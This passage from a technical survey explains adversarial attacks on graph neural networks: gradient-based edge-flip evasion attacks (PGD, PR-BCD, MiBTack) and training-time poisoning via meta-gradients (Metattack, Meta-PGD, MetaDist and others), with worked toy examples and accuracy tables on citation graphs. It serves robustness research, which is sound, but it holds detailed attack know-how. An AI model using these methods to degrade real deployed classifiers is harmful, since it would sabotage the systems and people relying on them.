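With millions of entries, the program finds $\mu$ by bisection. It starts with an interval that must contain $\mu$, from the smallest entry minus 1 to the largest entry (here, $-0.8$ to $0.9$). The midpoint, 0.05, leaves a sum of 1.65, so $\mu$ must be larger. The next midpoint, 0.475, leaves a sum of 0.65, so $\mu$ must be smaller. Each trial halves the interval, and eleven trials determine $\mu$ to within 0.001.

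Once the budget is full, the projection subtracts the same amount from every pair's weight, so a pair gains weight only if its gradient step exceeds that amount. A flip that looks harmful to the victim can therefore lose weight when other flips look more harmful.

This competition can correct a mistake that a greedy attacker would be stuck with. In the toy model from the previous section, a node's score is the average of its own value, 0, and its only neighbour's value, 2. The attacker can delete the neighbour or insert one with value $-1$. If he deletes a fraction $d$ of the old edge and inserts a fraction $i$ of the new one, the score is

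$$\frac{2(1-d)-i}{2-d+i}.$$

A greedy attacker with one flip chooses the insertion, which leaves the score at $1/3$. PGD with small steps also begins by raising $i$ faster than $d$, but once $i+d$ passes $2/3$, the gradient is steeper in $d$ than in $i$. When the budget is full, each projection subtracts the same amount from both, so $d$ rises by as much as $i$ falls. PGD ends at the best single flip, $d=1$ and $i=0$, where the score is 0.

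### Turning fractions into flips

The toy example ends on a whole flip, but a relaxed solution often contains fractional values. Xu and colleagues treat each value as the probability of making the corresponding flip. They draw 20 random sets of flips, discard those that exceed the budget, and keep the set that causes the most misclassifications.

The projection enforces the budget only on average. With flip probabilities $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$, a draw makes both of the first two flips with probability $0.6\times0.4=0.24$, which exceeds the budget of 1. It makes neither with probability $0.4\times0.6=0.24$, which leaves the budget unused. Only 52% of draws make exactly one flip.

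Twenty draws are nearly always enough to find a set of flips within the budget. If the values add up to a whole-number budget, each draw has at least a 50% chance of staying within it, so the chance that all 20 exceed it is below one in a million. Unused flips are a more practical concern. If a solution on Cora spread a budget of 271 flips over 542 pairs, with a value of 0.5 each, the number of flips in a draw would have a standard deviation of about 12, and a typical permitted draw would leave several flips unused.

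Geisler and colleagues therefore replace one of the random draws with the $\Delta$ largest values. In the small example, this always selects the first flip. This choice uses the whole budget and guarantees a permitted set of flips, though they note that it may introduce a bias. They also advise monitoring the error the relaxation causes. Even a carefully rounded attack gives only an upper bound on the accuracy a model would keep under the strongest attack, because more damaging edits may exist.

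### A fractional graph is not an average of whole graphs

PGD maximizes the loss on a single graph with fractional edges. This differs from the expected loss over the graphs it might draw by treating the edge values as probabilities.

Return to the node whose score is 1, the average of 0 and 2. Inserting half of an edge to a node with value $-1$ gives

$$\frac{0+2-0.5}{2.5}=0.6.$$

A random draw with probability 0.5 gives either the original score, 1, or the score after the full insertion, $1/3$, with a mean of about 0.67. The fractional graph therefore makes the insertion look more damaging than it will be on average after rounding.

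A deletion has the opposite error. Deleting half of the edge to the neighbour gives $1/1.5\approx0.67$, but the two possible draws give 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The half-insertion therefore looks better for the attacker than the half-deletion on the fractional graph (0.6 against 0.67), but the half-deletion is better on average over the draws (0.5 against 0.67). This is another form of the insertion bias in greedy gradient attacks.

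The discrepancy disappears when every value is 0 or 1, so it is most harmful when the optimization ends with many values in between. An attacker could instead estimate the expected loss from sampled graphs at every step, or use the Gumbel-softmax, which draws nearly discrete samples that still have gradients. Xu and colleagues sample only after the optimization, but they score each of the 20 draws on the discrete graph, so the error affects the search that produced the probabilities but not the final choice among the draws.

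### What PGD achieved in 2019

Xu and colleagues attacked a two-layer GCN with fixed weights and limited the number of flips to 5% of the number of edges. They compared PGD with a greedy gradient attack and with DICE, a heuristic that randomly removes edges within classes and adds edges between them. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test nodes that the GCN misclassified, averaged over five data splits.

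| | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 18.2% | 28.9% |
| DICE | 18.9% | 29.8% |
| Greedy | 25.2% | 34.6% |
| PGD, cross-entropy loss | 28.0% | 36.0% |
| PGD, margin loss ($\mathcal L_{\text{CW}}$) | 27.8% | 37.1% |

On both graphs, the better version of PGD added at least 40% more errors than the greedy attack. With about 271 flips on Cora, PGD added 98 errors among the test nodes and the greedy attack added 70. Larger budgets had diminishing returns. In a separate series of runs on Cora, PGD with cross-entropy raised the error rate to 27.9% with a budget of 5% of the edges, 32.7% with 10%, 36.7% with 15% and 40.2% with 20%.

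These results showed that gradient methods could work on discrete graphs, which some earlier authors had doubted. Evolutionary search has since found more damaging edits, so the results are no longer a good guide to the strongest possible attack. They also don't show how much of the damage requires a relaxation. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards an Efficient and General Framework of Robust Training*, used a greedy attack that flips several edges per gradient computation and reached 25.8% on Cora and 35.2% on Citeseer in much less time than PGD. They also tried a search without gradients, which repeatedly flips a random batch of node pairs and keeps the flips only if the loss rises. It reached 24.9% on Cora, about two thirds of the increase that PGD achieved.

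So joint optimization does help, but much of the damage is easy to do. A citation graph has millions of possible edges between unrelated papers, and many of them would hurt a GCN to some degree if added.

### Which nodes should the loss attack?

Raising a node's cross-entropy is usually a reasonable way to attack a single target. In a global attack, though, the loss also determines how the budget is divided among nodes, and cross-entropy favours those that are already misclassified.

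The derivative of a node's cross-entropy with respect to the raw score of its correct class, before the softmax, has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct class. This is 0.1 for a correctly classified node with $p=0.9$ and 0.9 for a misclassified node with $p=0.1$. Cross-entropy therefore gives nine times the weight to a node that the attacker has already succeeded on. In some runs by Geisler and colleagues, accuracy fell in the first steps and then recovered almost to its clean level while the cross-entropy kept rising.

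The margin loss has a different fault. Geisler and colleagues used a version that compares raw scores and is zero past the decision boundary, $\min(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y,\,0)$. It ignores misclassified nodes but gives all the others the same weight, however far they are from the boundary. In the worst case, the attacker spends the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing any of their classes.

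An attacker who only wants to lower accuracy does best to start with the correctly classified nodes nearest the decision boundary and move on as soon as each one is misclassified. Geisler and colleagues proved that this order is optimal under two assumptions: the attacked nodes don't influence one another, and a node with a wider margin never needs fewer edits. The proof is an exchange argument. If an attacker targets a harder node and skips an easier one, swapping them never requires more edits. Neither assumption holds exactly in a GCN, but the second is reasonable for the easiest nodes. On Cora-ML, the 22.9% of nodes with the narrowest margins each needed only one edit.

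Geisler and colleagues proposed two losses that follow this order more closely. Masked cross-entropy averages the ordinary cross-entropy over the correctly classified nodes only. The tanh margin is

$$\tanh\big(\max_{c\ne y}z_c-z_y\big).$$

Its slope is 1 at the decision boundary, 0.42 when the two scores differ by 1, and 0.01 when they differ by 3. It therefore gives the most weight to nodes near the boundary, on either side.

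The table shows a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML after an attack with a 5% budget. Accuracy without an attack is 82.7%. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Loss | Greedy | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.1% | 76.7% |
| Margin loss on raw scores | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 71.3% | 76.0% |
| Tanh margin | 71.7% | 72.6% |

Changing the loss matters much more than changing the search. With cross-entropy, PGD and the greedy attack are within half a point of each other. Masked cross-entropy raises the greedy attack's damage from 5.6 points to 11.4, and the tanh margin raises PGD's from 6.0 to 10.1. With its best loss, the greedy attack is slightly stronger than PGD, which reverses the 2019 ranking.

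Masked cross-entropy barely helps PGD because of the projection. Once a node is misclassified, its loss has no gradient, so the flips responsible for the error stop gaining weight. But the projection still subtracts $\mu$ from them at every step. Eventually the flips become too weak, the GCN classifies the node correctly again, and the cycle repeats. A greedy attack doesn't have this problem because its flips stay in place. The tanh margin avoids it by continuing to push a node for some distance past the decision boundary, so the node can stay misclassified even after its flips lose some weight.

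The poor result for the margin loss contrasts with the success of Xu and colleagues, who defined theirs on probabilities instead of raw scores. With two classes, the difference between the probabilities equals $\tanh$ of half the difference between the raw scores, so below its cap $\kappa$, their loss has nearly the same shape as the tanh margin. This may explain much of the disagreement, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

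### Attacking graphs too large to write down

PGD keeps a value and a gradient for every pair of nodes, so its memory use grows with the square of the number of nodes. On PubMed, a citation graph of 19,717 papers, one full adjacency matrix takes 1.56 GB, and an attack needs about 20 GB because it also stores gradients and intermediate results. On arXiv, a graph of 169,343 papers, Geisler and colleagues estimate that PGD would need about 1 TB.

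A list of the arXiv graph's existing edges takes only 23 MB, but the attacker can't work from that list alone. He also needs gradients for edges that don't exist yet, and the program must represent each of those edges explicitly to compute its gradient.

Geisler and colleagues' solution, projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), relies on the fact that the final solution uses very few pairs. It optimizes a random block of pairs at a time and keeps the promising ones:

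1. Draw $b$ random node pairs and start their flip values at zero.
2. Run the GNN on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute the gradient for the $b$ pairs only.
3. Take a gradient step and project the values into the budget, as in PGD.
4. Discard the pairs whose value is zero and draw new random pairs in their place. If more than half of the values are above zero, discard the lowest ones so that half of the block is new.
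5. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the remaining values with a shrinking step size.
6. Return to the round with the highest loss and round its values to whole flips.

If the block contains every pair and step 4 is left out, this is essentially ordinary PGD. The extra memory grows with $b$ instead of with the square of the number of nodes. On the arXiv graph, Geisler and colleagues used a block of ten million pairs, which took about 4 GB of memory. Training the GCN and attacking it took less than two minutes in total.

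PR-BCD may never sample most of the possible edges. Products, a graph of about 2.4 million Amazon products, has roughly three trillion node pairs. With blocks of ten million and 400 rounds of replacement, the attack can sample at most about four billion of them, or a little over one in a thousand. If many edges are nearly interchangeable, a random sample will still contain enough harmful ones, but this low coverage would be a serious weakness if only a handful of edges were harmful.

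The evidence mostly supports this. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, PR-BCD reduced a GCN's accuracy to 64.5%, compared with 66.2% for ordinary PGD, so sampling random blocks did not weaken the attack. But each block covered a quarter of all node pairs. Geisler and colleagues found that block size matters more on larger graphs, although running the attack for longer compensates for a small block. Ordinary PGD can't be run on the largest graphs, so how much sampling weakens the attack there is unknown.

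Products is the largest graph on which they attacked all nodes together. Changing about 2% of its edges, which is still more than a million edits, lowered a GNN's accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a classifier that ignores the edges.

Attacks on single nodes scale to larger graphs because the attacker considers only one node's edges. Geisler and colleagues ran such attacks on a citation graph of 111 million papers. The victim was PPRGo, a GNN that replaces repeated averaging over neighbours with a single average weighted by a variant of PageRank. Flipping an edge changes these weights, so they derived a differentiable formula for the target node's updated weights. With a budget of edge flips equal to a quarter of the target's degree, the attack succeeded on around 90% of the targets.

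They also compared PR-BCD with SGA, an attack that chooses its edits on a linearized GCN and considers only part of the graph. On arXiv, again with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree, PR-BCD made a standard GCN misclassify 92% of the targets and SGA 58%. Much of this gap arises because PR-BCD computed its gradients on the GCN itself. When the victim was the linearized GCN, so that both attacks chose their edits using the victim model, the figures were 91% and 83%.

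Random blocks also work without a relaxation. In the greedy version, GR-BCD, the attacker flips the pairs with the largest gradients in each block and then draws a new block. The block can be smaller than the budget, which makes GR-BCD even more scalable, according to *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023). On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, GR-BCD was stronger than PR-BCD against a standard GCN, reducing its accuracy to 62.2%. When Geisler and colleagues applied the same edits to other models, PR-BCD's edits lowered accuracy more in several cases. PPRGo's accuracy, for example, was 72.6% under GR-BCD's edits and 70.0% under PR-BCD's. The relaxation therefore doesn't always make the attack stronger, but it lets the attacker revise earlier choices, which Geisler and colleagues consider particularly useful against models other than the GCN.

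Later studies have widely adopted PR-BCD. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used it to attack a defended model on the arXiv graph with a block of only one million node pairs, and *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) extended it to attacks on the training data.

### Searching for the smallest successful attack

All of these attacks try to do the most damage within a fixed budget. For a single target node, it is often more useful to find the fewest flips that change its class. A fixed budget may be too small to change the class, or so large that some flips are unnecessary and make the attack easier to notice. The minimum number of flips also measures how robust that node is.

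*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) solves this version with an attack called MiBTack, which adjusts the budget while PGD is running. After each gradient step and projection, MiBTack turns every nonzero value into a whole flip and checks whether the target is misclassified. If it is, the budget shrinks by at least one flip; otherwise, it grows by at least one. The search crosses the decision boundary repeatedly, with smaller and smaller steps, and records the smallest budget that works. Each check uses a discrete graph, so a fractional attack that would fail after rounding doesn't count as a success.

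MiBTack uses a different projection. It subtracts the $(\Delta+1)$-th largest value from every entry and then clips, which leaves at most $\Delta$ values above zero. Applied to $(0.9, 0.7, 0.2)$ with a budget of 1, it subtracts 0.7 and gives $(0.2, 0, 0)$, where the projection of Xu and colleagues gave $(0.6, 0.4, 0)$. With only one nonzero value, rounding can't exceed the budget. However, the values no longer behave like probabilities, and the attack explores fewer combinations of partial flips.

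To choose its starting direction, MiBTack tries one step toward each wrong class and begins with the one that changes the loss most. It does this because the wrong class with the highest probability does not always take the fewest flips to reach.

Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 nodes in each of four graphs. MiBTack changed the GCN's prediction for every target, and the table gives the total number of flips it needed. The first column of figures is for a version of the method that uses greedy search instead of PGD.

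| | Greedy search | MiBTack | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 385 | 330 | 14% |
| Citeseer | 484 | 444 | 8% |
| PolBlogs | 2,038 | 1,961 | 4% |
| PubMed | 357 | 348 | 3% |

Joint optimization needs fewer flips, but the reduction is mostly small. On Cora and PubMed, the average target needs fewer than 1.5 flips, and when one flip is enough, joint optimization has no advantage over a good ranking. PolBlogs should be a better test because its nodes have many more neighbours and the average target needs nearly eight flips, but the reduction there is only 4%. Either the greedy choices were already close to the best ones, or both methods missed much better combinations.

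The results can't settle which, because MiBTack doesn't prove that its answer is minimal. If it needs five flips to change a node's class, four flips that it never tried might also have worked. Its flip counts are best read as upper bounds on each node's robustness. Even so, they show that robustness is uneven across nodes. Nodes with more neighbours generally needed more flips, but on both Cora and Citeseer many nodes changed class after fewer flips than half their number of neighbours. An attacker who sets every budget equal to the node's degree, as Zhang and colleagues did for the ordinary PGD attacks in their comparison, will waste flips on many targets and still fail on some of the others.

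## Poisoning: taking the gradient through training

Attacks such as PGD hold the victim's weights fixed. If the victim trains on the altered graph instead, each flip changes both the neighbourhoods that the model averages over and the weights that it learns. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann accounted for both effects by differentiating through the training run.

### The two effects of a flip

Let $J(A,\theta)$ be a loss that the attacker wants to raise, usually the victim's loss on the unlabelled nodes, and let $\theta^*(A)$ be the weights that result from training on the graph $A$. In the bilevel problem, the attacker looks for the flips that raise $J(A,\theta^*(A))$ the most. The graph appears twice in this expression, once directly and once through the trained weights, so the chain rule gives two terms:

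$$\frac{dJ}{dA}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dA}.$$

The first term is the gradient that an evasion attacker uses. The second describes how changing the graph changes the trained weights, and through them the loss. Their sum is called the meta-gradient, a name from meta-learning, where researchers use the same technique to tune the settings of a learning algorithm, such as its initial weights. Zügner and Günnemann treat the adjacency matrix as one of these settings.

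The difficulty is that $\theta^*$ has no formula to differentiate. But training is a sequence of simple steps, and each step has a derivative. Suppose training consists of one gradient step from random weights $\theta_0$ with learning rate $\alpha$:

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{train}}(A,\theta_0).$$

The starting weights don't depend on the graph, so

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dA}=-\alpha\,\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\text{train}}}{\partial A\,\partial\theta}(A,\theta_0).$$

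A toy model with a single weight $w$ shows what this term adds. The model sums a node's own value and its neighbours' values, then multiplies the sum by $w$. A labelled node and a test node each have value 1, no neighbours and a target output of 1. The attacker considers adding an edge of weight $a$ from the labelled node to a node with value $-1$. With squared errors, the training loss is $\frac12(w(1-a)-1)^2$ and the test loss is $\frac12(w-1)^2$.

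One training step from $w=0$ with a learning rate of 0.5 gives $w_1=0.5(1-a)$. The new edge doesn't touch the test node, so the direct term is zero and an evasion attacker would have no reason to add it. But $dw_1/da=-0.5$, and the test loss has slope $-0.5$ at $w_1=0.5$, so the meta-gradient is $0.25$. Adding the whole edge ($a=1$) cancels the labelled node's value, so the weight stays at zero and the test loss rises from 0.125 to 0.5.

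With more steps, the effect of the graph accumulates:

$$\frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\Big(I-\alpha\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\text{train}}}{\partial\theta^2}\Big)\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\frac{\partial^2\mathcal L_{\text{train}}}{\partial A\,\partial\theta}.$$

Both second derivatives are taken at $\theta_t$. The last term is the graph's effect on this step. The first term carries forward its effect on all earlier steps, because a change in $\theta_t$ changes where the next step starts. Applying the rule $T$ times and inserting the result into the chain rule gives the meta-gradient for the whole run.

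In the toy model, a second training step reduces the meta-gradient from 0.25 to 0.0625, although the true effect of adding the edge grows from 0.375 to 0.47. The meta-gradient therefore depends on how many training steps the attacker uses. Like any gradient, it also gives only the rate of change at the edge's current value, which can differ from the effect of a full flip.

Computing $d\theta_T/dA$ in full is impractical. On Cora-ML, a linear surrogate model has $2{,}879\times7=20{,}153$ weights, and each has a derivative for each of 3.9 million node pairs, which makes about 80 billion numbers. Backpropagation works backwards from the final loss through the training steps, so it never forms the large matrices, but it must store the weights from every step. It also needs a gradient for every node pair, and Zügner and Günnemann put the practical limit at roughly 20,000 nodes on an ordinary GPU.

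### Metattack

Zügner and Günnemann's attack, usually called Metattack, combines the meta-gradient with greedy search. It is a gray-box attack whose surrogate model is the linearised GCN from Nettack, but with the softmax kept.

The attacker doesn't have the test nodes' labels. One option is to raise the loss on the labelled nodes, on the theory that a model that can't fit its training data will also do badly elsewhere. The other is to use predicted labels, as in PGD. Zügner and Günnemann call these variants Meta-Train and Meta-Self. Meta-Self works as follows:

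1. Train a surrogate on the clean graph and use it to label the unlabelled nodes. These labels stay fixed for the rest of the attack.
2. Train a new surrogate from random weights on the current graph, using only the real training labels. The experiments used 100 steps of gradient descent with momentum.
3. Compute this surrogate's loss on the unlabelled nodes, using the predicted labels, and backpropagate through all the training steps to the adjacency matrix.
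4. Reverse the sign of the meta-gradient for existing edges, as in other greedy attacks, and make the permitted flip with the highest score.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A flip must not isolate a node and must stay within Nettack's limit on the degree distribution, though dropping that limit made little difference to the damage.

With a budget of 399 flips on Cora-ML, the attacker trains a new surrogate 399 times and backpropagates through 100 steps each time. Zügner and Günnemann tried two ways to reduce this computation. A first-order approximation treats the final weights as constants, which drops the second term of the chain rule. The other also treats the weights as constants, but adds up the gradients with respect to the graph from every training step. It needs no second derivatives and doesn't have to store the weights.

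The edits were tested on victim models trained from scratch on the altered graph, with 10% of the nodes labelled. The table gives the percentage of unlabelled nodes that a GCN misclassified after an attack with a 5% budget.

| | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6% | 28.5% | 6.4% |
| DICE (random edits using true labels) | 18.0% | 28.9% | 11.2% |
| First-order approximation | 17.2% | 28.3% | 7.8% |
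| Summed gradients, training labels | 21.8% | 31.9% | 11.9% |
| Meta-Train | 22.0% | 30.3% | 16.3% |
| Meta-Self | 24.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Meta-gradient with true test labels | 21.0% | 34.2% | 25.6% |

The first-order approximation was almost useless, so it matters how the weights respond to the edits. Summing the gradients caused much of the full attack's damage on the citation graphs but less on PolBlogs. Using true test labels instead of predicted ones didn't consistently help, so wrong predictions don't seem to have been the main limit on the attack.

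Simulating more of the surrogate's training doesn't always give a better attack. Shortening that training from 100 steps to ten raised the GCN's error rate under Meta-Self to 29.7% on Cora-ML, but lowered it to 29.9% on Citeseer and 17.4% on PolBlogs.

In 2019, the 5% attack on Citeseer made the GCN less accurate than a logistic regression that ignored the citations and used only the words in each paper. The attacker's knowledge of the graph mattered, though. When the attacker saw only 30% of the nodes and had a 10% budget, the GCN's error rate rose to 21.2% on Cora-ML, but on Citeseer it was 28.7%, which is close to its level without an attack.

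### Why the damage is in the weights

Zügner and Günnemann separated poisoning's effect on the trained weights from its effect on the input graph by swapping weights between graphs. They changed 25% of Cora-ML's edges, then trained one model on the clean graph and another on the poisoned one. The model trained on the clean graph had 85% accuracy on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. The model trained on the poisoned graph had only 52% accuracy on the clean graph.

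So the edits did little harm to a model that had already learned good weights. Most of the damage came from training on the edited graph, and restoring the clean graph afterwards didn't undo it. In terms of the chain rule, the direct effect accounted for two percentage points of the damage and the effect through the weights accounted for 33.

The split is not always this uneven. In experiments by Xu and colleagues on Cora with a 5% budget, Metattack's edits raised a GCN's error rate from 18.2% to 22.7% when it kept its original weights, and to 29.6% when it was retrained. The direct effect was therefore about 40% of the total increase. On Citeseer it was about a fifth.

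The kinds of edges that Metattack changes don't explain its strength. On Cora-ML, the edits divided up like this:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Edges removed | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Edges added | 9.4% | 71.4% |

This is the usual pattern for attacks on citation graphs. DICE uses the true labels to follow it perfectly, but does far less damage. Zügner and Günnemann also compared the added edges with ordinary ones by the degrees of their endpoints and the number of shortest paths through each edge. They found no clear difference, except that the added edges were slightly more likely to join distant nodes with few neighbours.

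Only labelled nodes contribute to the training loss, and a two-layer GCN's prediction for each one depends only on the graph within two steps of it. An edge flip can therefore affect the weights only if at least one of its endpoints is within two steps of a labelled node. Zhan and Pei (2022), in *Dealing with the unevenness*, found that the flips chosen by Metattack and PGD were closely tied to the training set and spread unevenly over the graph. In their account, the attack works by making the training nodes unrepresentative of the rest.

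This suggests that a defender with spare labels could easily weaken the attack by training on different nodes. Benchmarks usually set aside a validation set of labelled nodes for tuning the model. Zhan and Pei found that training on this set instead of the original training set severely weakened the attack. Benchmark results therefore depend on the attacker knowing exactly which nodes the victim will learn from.

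Zhan and Pei's Black-Box Gradient Attack replaces all true labels with provisional ones from spectral clustering, which groups nodes by their pattern of connections. It then uses $k$-fold training, which divides the nodes into $k$ groups and varies which groups the surrogate trains on, so that the flips don't gather around one fixed training set. They report that the attack does stable damage without access to the victim's training set.

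### Three ways to relax the poisoning problem

Metattack chooses one flip at a time, like the greedy evasion attacks. Relaxing all the flips together would avoid this, but each change to the relaxed graph also changes the trained weights. The three main attempts at this handle the weights very differently.

The min-max attack of Xu and colleagues alternates between the two problems. Starting from a fractional graph, it trains the weights for a few steps, updates all the flips with one step of projected gradient descent, and repeats. They used 20 training steps per round, and projected and rounded the flips as in their evasion attack. In symbols, with $s$ the vector of relaxed flips, the attacker solves

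$$\max_{s\in\mathcal S}\ \min_\theta\ \mathcal L(s,\theta).$$

The gradient for $s$ treats the current weights as constants, so the attack doesn't have to backpropagate through training. This is exact if training has minimised the same loss that the attacker is raising, because $\partial\mathcal L/\partial\theta=0$ at the minimum and the second term of the chain rule vanishes. But a real victim minimises its loss on the labelled nodes, while the attacker wants to raise the loss on the others, so the dropped term is generally not zero.

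Even so, the min-max attack did well in its original test. With a 5% budget, it made the retrained GCN misclassify 30.8% of test nodes on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Metattack. On Citeseer, its better version reached 39.6% and Metattack 39.7%. Xu and colleagues warn that this comparison is not quite fair. The weights came from the alternating procedure and may have been poorly trained, so some of the errors could come from the training instead of the flips.

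An attacker could also ignore how the edits change the trained weights and hope that flips from an evasion attack still work after retraining. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, AAAI 2026) tested this for attacks on the whole graph. A GCN had 82.8% accuracy on Cora without an attack. After training on PGD's edits, it had 83.7% when PGD used the cross-entropy loss and 80.5% when it used the margin loss, so only the margin-loss edits reduced accuracy. Nettack's targeted edits remain much more effective after retraining, probably because they change the target's own neighbourhood and the budget isn't spread over thousands of nodes.

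Meta-PGD, an attack from 2022, combines the full meta-gradient with PGD. At each iteration, the attacker trains a model on the fractional graph, backpropagates through that training, moves all the flips along the meta-gradient and projects them back into the budget. At the end, the attacker samples 100 sets of whole flips within the budget and keeps the most harmful one.

This is the most direct relaxation of the bilevel problem. The number of training runs depends on the number of iterations rather than the number of flips. With 200 iterations on Cora-ML, it needs half as many training runs as Metattack for a 5% budget, and the gap widens as the budget grows. But the optimisation can fail to converge when it starts from a graph with no flips, so the attacker may have to start from edits made against another model. The attacker also has to take smaller steps than in ordinary PGD and limit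 the size of the gradient.

The Differentiable Graph Attack, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Everything Perturbed All at Once*, introduced, makes the opposite trade. It simulates very little of the training in order to save time. Instead of a vector of flips, it optimizes a matrix of log-probabilities for every possible edge:

1. Train a surrogate once, on the clean graph.
2. Sample a sparse graph by adding random noise to the log-probabilities and keeping the $k$ highest-scoring edges for each node.
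3. Update the surrogate's weights by one gradient step on the sampled graph, as a stand-in for full retraining.
4. Compute the gradient of the attack loss and adjust the log-probabilities, then return to step 2.
5. At the end, score each possible flip by how far its probability has moved from the original graph, and sample $\Delta$ flips with chances that depend on these scores. Repeat the sampling and keep the set with the best attack loss.

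The budget is used only in the last step, so one optimisation can serve several budgets. The table compares the attack with Metattack (Meta-Self) at a 5% budget. It lists the accuracy of a retrained GCN, so lower values are better for the attacker.

| | Citeseer | Cora | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, no attack | 71.8% | 83.6% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy, Metattack | 66.9% | 75.5% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy, Differentiable Graph Attack | 66.9% | 78.1% | 87.0% |
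| Time, Metattack | 114 s | 172 s | 225 s |
| Time, Differentiable Graph Attack | 14 s | 15 s | 13 s |
| GPU memory, Metattack | 17.6 GB | 22.0 GB | 18.5 GB |
| GPU memory, Differentiable Graph Attack | 1.3 GB | 1.6 GB | 1.1 GB |

The savings are large and consistent. The claim that the attack is nearly as strong as the best alternatives holds on Citeseer but not on PolBlogs, where it did less than half of Metattack's damage. On the citation graphs, it was stronger than Metattack at very small budgets. With 1% of the edges flipped, it lowered accuracy on Cora to 79.9%, compared with 82.1% for Metattack. Further flips added little, perhaps because the attack optimizes each edge's probability without regard to how many edges will be flipped.

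The Differentiable Graph Attack has two versions. The table shows the simpler one, which leaves out how the single weight update depends on the graph. The other version approximates this dependence, but it was weaker in seven of nine tests. This looks like the reverse of the result for Metattack, where leaving out the dependence ruined the attack. The likely reason is that Metattack tracks the dependence through 100 steps of training, while a single step from an already trained model may poorly predict the effect of full retraining.

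### Which nodes should the meta-gradient favour?

As in evasion attacks, cross-entropy wastes part of the budget on nodes that are already misclassified. GraD, a 2023 attack, replaces the log-probability of the predicted label with the probability itself and keeps the rest of Metattack's design. If $q$ is that probability, a node's weight in the gradient becomes proportional to $q(1-q)$ instead of $1-q$. The weight is largest for nodes with $q$ near 1/2 and close to zero for nodes that the model classifies confidently, whether correctly or not.

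Peng and Xu's attack, MetaDist, changes the labels as well as the loss. Metattack assigns each unlabelled node a single predicted class, even when the surrogate is almost undecided between two. MetaDist keeps the full set of class probabilities. A "teacher" model supplies probabilities $p_c$, a "student" trained on the current poisoned graph supplies probabilities $q_c$, and the attacker looks for the flip that pushes the two apart as measured by

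$$D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_c q_c\log\frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

This is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. The more common form swaps $P$ and $Q$, and it has the same weakness as cross-entropy.

With two classes, it is easy to work out how much weight the reverse form gives to each node. If $p$ and $q$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for one of the classes, the derivative with respect to the difference between the student's raw scores is

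$$q(1-q)\left[\log\frac{q}{1-q}-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right].$$

So the weight is GraD's weight multiplied by the gap between the student's and the teacher's log-odds. When the student's probability for the node's class is $q=0.5$, the weight has magnitude 1.15 if the teacher's probability was 0.99, but only 0.10 if it was 0.6. MetaDist therefore concentrates on nodes that a clean model would classify confidently and that the attack has already made uncertain. It also continues to target a node for a while after the student's prediction changes. If the teacher's probability was 0.99, the weight is still 0.61 when the student's probability for the original class has fallen to 0.1.

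This fits what Peng and Xu observed. GraD's misclassified nodes mostly had confidence between 0.4 and 0.7 in the wrong class, while MetaDist's were often close to 1. Peng and Xu also credit the size of MetaDist's gradients, which were more than ten times as large as GraD's among undecided nodes. But multiplying a loss by ten multiplies the score of every flip by ten and leaves the greedy choice unchanged, so only the relative weights of the nodes can matter.

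MetaDist also updates the teacher, moving it by one gradient step per flip with the student's last training gradient. Metattack's predicted labels come from the clean graph and stay fixed, even though each flip moves the poisoned graph further from the clean one. Retraining the teacher on the poisoned graph would make it a copy of the student, leaving no difference between the two for the attack to increase.

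The following accuracies are for a GCN retrained after changes to 5% of the edges.

| | Cora | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82.8% | 85.6% | 72.1% | 95.2% |
| Metattack | 75.2% | 80.6% | 68.3% | 77.6% |
| GraD | 69.5% | 79.9% | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| MetaDist | 67.2% | 73.8% | 57.6% | 68.1% |
| MetaDist with the ordinary divergence | 75.0% | 78.6% | 67.4% | 75.0% |
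| MetaDist with a fixed teacher | 68.4% | 76.3% | 61.5% | 72.4% |

The loss matters more than the moving teacher on every graph. With the ordinary divergence, MetaDist loses most of its advantage over Metattack on Cora and Citeseer. This matches the evidence from evasion attacks, where the loss also made more difference than the search method. MetaDist far outperforms Metattack even though it keeps the same greedy search and relaxes nothing beyond the gradient.

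Its edits also transferred from the GCN surrogate to a graph attention network (GAT), a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The GAT's accuracy fell from 84.4% to 78.6% on Cora and from 85.6% to 76.8% on Cora-ML. An older attack that averages gradients over several rounds did about as well on Cora-ML, reducing accuracy to 76.9%.

Comparisons across papers need care because the same attack can give very different results. In the tests of the Differentiable Graph Attack, GraD barely worked on Cora, leaving the GCN with 82.3% accuracy, whereas Peng and Xu measured 69.5% with the same budget and nearly the same clean accuracy. The two papers agree on Metattack to within half a point, so GraD must be sensitive to some detail of the setup. Results for Metattack on DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks without using labels, vary even more. Zügner and Günnemann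 found that DeepWalk's accuracy on PolBlogs fell from 94.7% to 41.0%, while Liu and colleagues found that it fell only from 95.5% to 92.2%.

### Poisoning GNNs that use language models

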